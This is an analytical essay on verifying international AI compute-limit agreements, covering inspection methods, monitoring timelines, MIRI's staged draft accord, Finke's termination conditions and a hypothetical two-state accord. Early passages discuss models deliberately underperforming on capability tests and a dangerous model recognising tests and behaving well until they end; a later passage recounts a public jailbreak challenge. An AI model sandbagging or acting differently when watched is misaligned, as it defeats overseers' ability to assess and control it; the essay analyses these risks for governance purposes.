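The tests themselves are harder to get right. A poor score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. A developer could also train a model to do badly, and a model might underperform deliberately. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to rule this out for sufficiently advanced systems. The 2026 *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, reports that AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' means of testing them. MIRI wants governments to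 halt the development of the most powerful AI, which gives it reason to stress the danger but also to present verification as workable.

A high score on a test for dangerous capabilities is better evidence than a low one, because inspectors who see a model complete a dangerous task know that it can, while a model that fails one test might still complete the task in another.

### Can access replace missing technology?

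Scher and Thiergart's main reply to pessimists is that governments could do without much of the missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors can count chips in person instead of checking their location remotely. Without a secure meter, they can often tell what the chips are doing by reading the code. When no protected chip is available, they can watch an evaluation alongside the developer's staff. These would be the methods to use if a rule had to take effect within months.

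Verification requires access that rivals are least willing to grant. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that model weights and code could be as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons. They also assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They therefore show what governments could verify if they wanted to badly enough, but not that governments would agree to it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Coe and Vaynman found that the same trade-off explains why arms control is rare.

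The methods differ widely in how much they reveal, so governments don't have to choose between full access and none.

| What inspectors may do | What they can check | What they may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a site has no power | That its chips are idle | The site's location and size |
| Inspect cables and network equipment | That connections are too slow for efficient large-scale training | The layout of the site |
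| Read code once, then monitor power and traffic | That the site is still doing approved work | Code and perhaps model designs, during the first visit |
| Read code at any time | What the chips are running | Potentially most of the developer's secrets |

Inspecting network equipment seems the best compromise for an early stage, since it needs neither new chips nor access to code. Governments can also make inspectors' access less risky by keeping AI data centres away from military bases, so that inspectors see less that is unrelated to AI.

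Access to every declared building also won't reveal a hidden one, which is the same problem as with Belmark's undeclared missiles. An inspector in a large data centre won't notice eight chips in somebody's office.

### How long the missing methods would take

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. One version of their plan requires special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. For their estimate, they deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including that algorithms improve rapidly and that training across many small sites is easy.

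Estimates for individual methods vary more:

| Method | Time | Cost | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and counts | Under 1 year | No figure | Scher and Thiergart |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Under 1 year | No figure | Scher and Thiergart |
| Locating chips by timed signals | 2–4 years | Under $1 million over several years, for setup and maintenance | Time: Scher and Thiergart; cost: Brass and Aarne, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
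| Repeating parts of a training run | 1–5 years | No figure | Scher and Thiergart |
| Proving that the tested model is the one in use | 1–4 years | No figure | Scher and Thiergart |
| Sealed processors that monitor chips | 2–5 years | No figure | Scher and Thiergart |
| Meters built into chips | 1.5–4 years to develop, then 4 to spread | No figure | Aarne and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
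| Traffic gateway, demonstration only | A few months | A small team's pay, plus cheaper parts | Cankaya and colleagues |

These are rough judgements from a small circle of researchers. Onni Aarne and Aaron Scher, who worked on several of the estimates in the table, are also among Harack's co-authors, so agreement between the estimates is weak evidence that they are right. None of the estimates comes from a chipmaker, although chipmakers would have to do much of the work. The missing costs are also a serious gap, because a government needs them to compare a monitoring programme with its alternatives.

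The estimates also count from the start of serious work. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one kind of sealed processor in less than two years. If nobody has paid for the work, the processor may still be far from ready two years later. As with the nuclear testing treaty, a forecast has to include both the wait until governments want verification and the time the engineering takes.

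Waiting may also make it harder to require meters. Governments can require them in new chips because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that this advantage could fade by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. If development began in January 2027, meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, so even the fastest schedule would narrowly miss the pessimistic date.

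### Whether a more capable system is safe

Everything discussed so far is compliance verification or supports it. An agreement designed to relax its limits later also needs readiness verification, which here means establishing that a more powerful system would be safe.

No agreed test exists for this. Scher and Thiergart chose the size of training runs as their main example partly because AI safety was too poorly understood to define dangerous development directly. They also advise against relying on current evaluations to show how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do. Some dangers appear only when a model interacts with the outside world, so testers may not be able to reproduce them beforehand.

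Tests would be even less informative if a model could recognise them. Suppose inspectors think there is a 30% chance that a new model would behave dangerously in use. A safe model passes their tests 95% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time. A pass lowers the chance of danger to about 8%. If a dangerous model can usually tell when it is being tested, and behaves well until the test ends, it might pass 80% of the time. A pass would then lower the chance of danger only to about 27%. Inspectors might not know which case they were in, since a pass would look the same in both.

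One alternative is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe for a particular use. Airlines and the oil industry already use them. A certifier could check whether a developer had followed its safety case, for example by confirming which model it was running and which safeguards were on. It would be much harder to judge whether the argument is sound. Engineers can support a case for a new aircraft with the record of similar aircraft, but a model more capable than any before it has no such record, and evidence from weaker models may not apply.

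MIRI suggests that evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed the development of the most advanced systems. That would be a good reason for an interim stage, but it is a hope with no timetable. The estimates in the table concern hardware, computation and the identity of models. Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate applies to rules on what data centres compute, so a government could not use it to predict when a safety finding would arrive.

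## Drafting a staged AI accord

Neither a safety test nor the stronger monitoring methods are ready, so a drafter has to decide which obligations can begin without them. Two detailed proposals differ on this.

### MIRI's six stages

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published for MIRI in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of 2025, took about four times that much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

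Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign this at once. An appendix sketches a path towards it, which they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

1. The United States and China promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as a first cyberattack on power grids or hospitals. Each begins tracking chips, and research on monitoring methods starts.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems, and warn each other before major training runs.
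3. They negotiate the limits and test methods for checking how chips are being used.
4. The limits take effect, together with inspections, chip tracking and restrictions on research.
5. Governments work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, including alignment and the concentration of power.
6. They put the solutions into practice and allow superintelligence to go ahead.

By December 2026 the two countries had only parts of the first two stages. Their planned incident channel resembles the one in stage two, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that it would probably focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Warning a rival about a training run before it starts would go much further.

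In MIRI's sketch, the limits in stage four follow tests of the monitoring, and stage six requires evidence that superintelligence can be built safely. If the tests never showed that the monitoring works, the United States and China would go on exchanging reports while their developers trained models of any size. The limits, once in place, would continue indefinitely without the evidence on safety. The agreement has no end date, and its Executive Council, at first just those two countries, decides by consensus, so either country could keep the limits in place. The sketch has no dates or default rule for either case.

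The first wait might be short because inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips, which requires little new technology. Scher and colleagues think the limits would work if governments adopted them now, but say the political will does not yet exist.

The second wait could last decades. Possible conditions for lifting the limits include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, and strong controls against misuse. The proposal does not specify how long the record must be or how many experts make a consensus. Leaving early would be difficult. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large AI clusters, and the others could still take military action if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. These terms would also make states more reluctant to join.

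### Finke's limits first

Finke focuses on how an agreement should end. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed specified an achievement that would end the treaty. Their terms for ending mainly covered how a dissatisfied state could leave.

He judges possible conditions for raising a compute cap by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition reflects the real level of risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
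2. Preservation of sovereignty: a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

The order depends on his assumptions that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. If governments' fears were stronger, accuracy would matter even more compared with the other three.

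| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limits have no planned end | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
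| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are Finke's own judgement. No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. Preparedness comes closest, but its medium score for verifiability seems too high, since he calls measuring it an open problem.

In one of his examples, Zou and colleagues had testers spend a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If an accord had used the first result as its trigger, it would have moved to the next stage relying on a defence that the public soon broke.

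Finke would therefore impose the cap first and write the conditions for raising it later. During the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change, and the parties would need to approve them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

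He chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If a state that had not signed began building a data centre big enough to catch up, the signatories would need to be free of the cap before it was finished. MIRI's 12 months would be too long for this.

If the parties never agreed on conditions, Finke's cap would end after five years, or seven with the extension, so a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and wait. Under MIRI's draft, a government could instead keep the limits in place by vetoing every change. Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions so that these are neither too lax nor too strict. If unanimity is unlikely, he suggests letting a chosen group of signatories decide, but that would not help if the group included the state that wanted to resume development. His recommendation also doesn't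 cover what happens if the parties accept the conditions and then never meet them, though presumably the cap would stay.

### How a fixed cap loosens

A fixed compute cap permits more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an earlier estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it falls to about a sixth.

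| Years after signing | Equivalent computation, 3 times more efficient a year | Equivalent computation, 6 times more efficient a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times the cap | 6 times the cap |
| 2 | 9 times | 36 times |
| 3 | 27 times | 216 times |
| 5 | 243 times | 7,776 times |

At the slower rate, a developer who kept to the cap in year five could train a model that would have needed 243 times as much computation on the day of signing.

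To reach their estimate, Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on its training computation *F* and on the quality of its algorithms, *b*:

C = k × ln F + b

Estimates of *k*, the effect of computation alone, averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single set of methods. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6.

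The result is very uncertain because small changes in *k* make a large difference. Central estimates for the three Llama families were 4, 5 and 20, and the full range ran from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. The rate may also differ for larger training runs, which Ho and colleagues had too little data to test.

They also measured progress without an accord. Under a cap, progress might slow because researchers could no longer try their ideas at full scale, or speed up because efficiency would be one of the few ways left to improve a model. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought about as much progress as two ordinary years.

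MIRI's draft deals with this by banning research that would make training much more efficient and by letting a technical body lower the cap. According to MIRI, the body's director could change the main thresholds in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need the Executive Council's approval.

### A short accord

Suppose Astria and Belmark want to limit AI, and their largest training runs so far have used 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. They could agree to the following terms.

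1. From the first day, neither state allows a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Existing models may stay in use.
2. Within six months, both states declare their data centres, register their chips, and let inspectors count the chips and examine the network equipment. They also supply records of past training runs to help engineers develop a monitoring method.
3. The next stage opens when a monitoring method passes a blind trial on 100 computing jobs. Fifty are forbidden training runs that the two states' engineers have disguised. The method must catch at least 45 of these and wrongly flag no more than five of the others. It must then pass a second trial with new jobs.
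4. A panel of five runs the trials, decides by majority and publishes every score. Each state appoints one member, and the accord names the other three, who come from other countries.
5. In the next stage, every declared data centre installs the method. The cap drops to what it would have been if it had fallen to a third every year since signing. It then continues to fall at that rate until it reaches 10²³ FLOP.
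6. If no method has passed after three years, the cap falls to a third of its level, and does so again after each further year.
7. If no method has passed after six years, the accord ends unless both states sign an extension of up to two years. During an extension the yearly cuts continue, and the states publish a list of the technical problems that remain. If a method does pass, the accord ends after ten years unless both renew it. Whenever the accord ends, the cap rises tenfold every six months until it no longer restricts anyone.
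8. Either state may withdraw on four months' notice, or immediately if the panel reports that the other has kept inspectors out for 30 days.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, only four of which specify a cap. The cap here is near the top of their range because the first inspections would be basic. A hidden site with 10,000 chips, roughly the smallest that investigators can usually find, would need about ten months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

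The trigger is a test of monitoring because the panel can score it. A method that judges each kind of job correctly 95% of the time would pass both trials in about 86% of cases. The second trial guards against developers passing by luck after repeated attempts, since a method that is right 85% of the time would pass a single trial about once in 20 attempts.

The two states can raise the cap whenever they both want to, and otherwise it ends on a set date. Nothing in the accord depends on a finding that advanced AI is safe. This avoids an unanswerable question, but the cap may end while more powerful systems are still dangerous.

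Both states accept the cap on the same day, so neither has to go first. Reading code reveals more than counting chips or inspecting cables, so the states can postpone it until they know whether the monitoring method requires it. They exchange training records early to avoid a problem with the nuclear testing treaty, which was delayed partly because American and Soviet negotiators tied a similar exchange of data to ratification.

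### The accord in three futures

The table shows the position just before the next stage opens or the accord ends. Figures for equivalent computation are multiples of the original cap.

| | Verified on time, after 3 years | Two years late, after 5 years | Never; accord ends after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap in force (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Equivalent computation at 3 times a year | 27 | 27 | 27 |
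| The same if the cap had stayed fixed | 27 | 243 | 729 |
| Equivalent computation at 6 times a year | 216 | 864 | 1,728 |
| The same if the cap had stayed fixed | 216 | 7,776 | 46,656 |
| Time for a hidden site of 10,000 chips to reach the cap | 10 months | 1 month | 11 days |

If a method passes on time and algorithms become three times more efficient a year, the best new models will match what a run of 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have produced at signing. That is about half the largest run before the accord. The cap then drops to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers who expect a pass will hurry to finish large runs first, so the lower cap should take effect soon after the panel reports. The states will still have to accept any models developers train in the meantime.

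At a sixfold annual rate, the same three years would allow new models equivalent to a training run more than four times the size of the largest before the accord. The interim stage would have slowed development but not kept it below the pre-accord frontier.

A two-year delay matters much less under this accord than under a fixed cap, at least at the slower rate. The yearly cuts also limit what a state can gain by obstructing the trials. After each cut, the interim cap is nine times the cap that would apply in the next stage. If the interim cap stayed at 10²⁶, it would be 27 times the next stage's cap after three years and 243 times after five. A state that wants larger training runs would still gain substantially from a cap nine times higher, but that gain does not grow as the delay continues.

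However, lower caps are easier to break in secret, so the cuts cannot replace the missing verification method for long. The accord therefore ends after six years without such a method.

The published scores would help the states judge whether a finding is just late or will never come. If a method caught 20 of the 50 disguised runs in the first year, 31 in the second and 39 in the third, it would be worth waiting longer. If it were still catching about 20 after three years, the states should prepare for the accord to end.

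If no finding ever comes, the two states will have had six years of slower development but no lasting limit. Both will have better algorithms and probably many more chips, so lifting the cap all at once could start a rush. If the cap instead rises tenfold every six months, runs as large as those before the accord will become legal again after about two years. A state could avoid this delay by withdrawing, so the gradual rise works only if both states fear a rush.

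Growth in the number of chips could also undermine the accord earlier. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that stop improving their AI while their computing power doubles every six months. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After a year it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

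In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to maintain the pause for 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, they could maintain it for 31.8 months, but if it cost twice as much, they could not maintain it at all. Even 31.8 months is less than the accord's first three years, and much less than the five-year pause in Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the costs and payoffs for illustration and modelled a complete halt, so his figures do not apply directly to a cap. But Astria and Belmark would face the same problem, and could respond by counting chips more often each year or by limiting new data centres.

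### Objections and replies

An interim cap could lead governments to believe they had stopped dangerous development when they had only slowed it. On Ho and colleagues' scale, leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms would have produced about 0.3 units of that even with computation held constant. A fixed cap on computation would then remove a little under half of the yearly improvement. Their range for the effect of algorithms is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the cap might remove as little as a tenth or as much as four-fifths. Slower progress can still be valuable, since it gives safety researchers more time. To avoid misleading anyone, the panel could publish a yearly estimate of how much progress the cap still allows.

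Others worry that a restriction that lasts until safety is proven will become permanent. MIRI's draft carries this risk because it has no end date and either country can block a change. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment will be, so governments should prepare for a long halt, which they can shorten if they later think that is safe. But both governments would have to agree to shorten it, and one that benefited from the limits could refuse.

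A long-stop date removes that risk but may let development resume before anyone knows how to do it safely. The choice depends mainly on how dangerous advanced AI is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, so they would probably reject a ten-year limit. Someone who thinks the danger is far smaller and expects large medical or economic benefits might want the cap to end sooner.

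The worry about permanence applies less to a fixed cap. With algorithms becoming three times more efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁶ would allow models as good as the old frontier after about three and a half years. Caps that fall every year and bans on research are much more likely to stop progress permanently.

A third objection is that limits would let a rival take the lead. If one country stopped alone, it would eventually lose its lead, though perhaps more slowly than the size of that lead suggests. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's assumption that a country six months behind would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. This is possible if the follower makes most of its progress by copying, because it has less to copy as it catches up. In Gan's model, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, a figure inferred from those assumptions, not measured.

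Limits on both countries avoid this problem but leave outsiders free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest competitor could catch up within a couple of years if nobody enforced a US-Chinese agreement globally. In a separate reply to this objection, MIRI argues that members could deny outsiders the chips they need. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Countries that joined could use the members' computing clusters for approved work.

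This reply is strong while the supply chain remains so narrow and the main chip-producing countries belong to the agreement, but weaker against a state willing to accept the consequences. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, and their last resort, attacking a rival's data centres, could start a war. MIRI also concedes that control will become harder the longer governments wait, because better algorithms will let outsiders do more with fewer chips. Astria and Belmark's accord has no plan for outsiders beyond the right to leave in four months, so it would work only while no other state was close behind.

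Governments that wait for perfect verification may never impose any limits. MIRI's path is open to this criticism because its first binding limits come only in stage four. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that avoiding training dangerous models would be far easier than containing them afterwards. Once such a model exists, inspectors have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one.

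Limits that nobody can check have problems too, because a country can break them in secret, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. But verification does not have to be perfect to deter cheating. At the start of the pause in Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time is enough, because each country gains so much from keeping the agreement. A country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success, which is too high if one success would be catastrophic.

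Governments can reduce that risk by matching the cap to the inspections they can already carry out. Chip registers, counts and limits on network connections, combined with satellite searches for large hidden sites, could support a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP while engineers worked on the monitoring needed for a lower cap.
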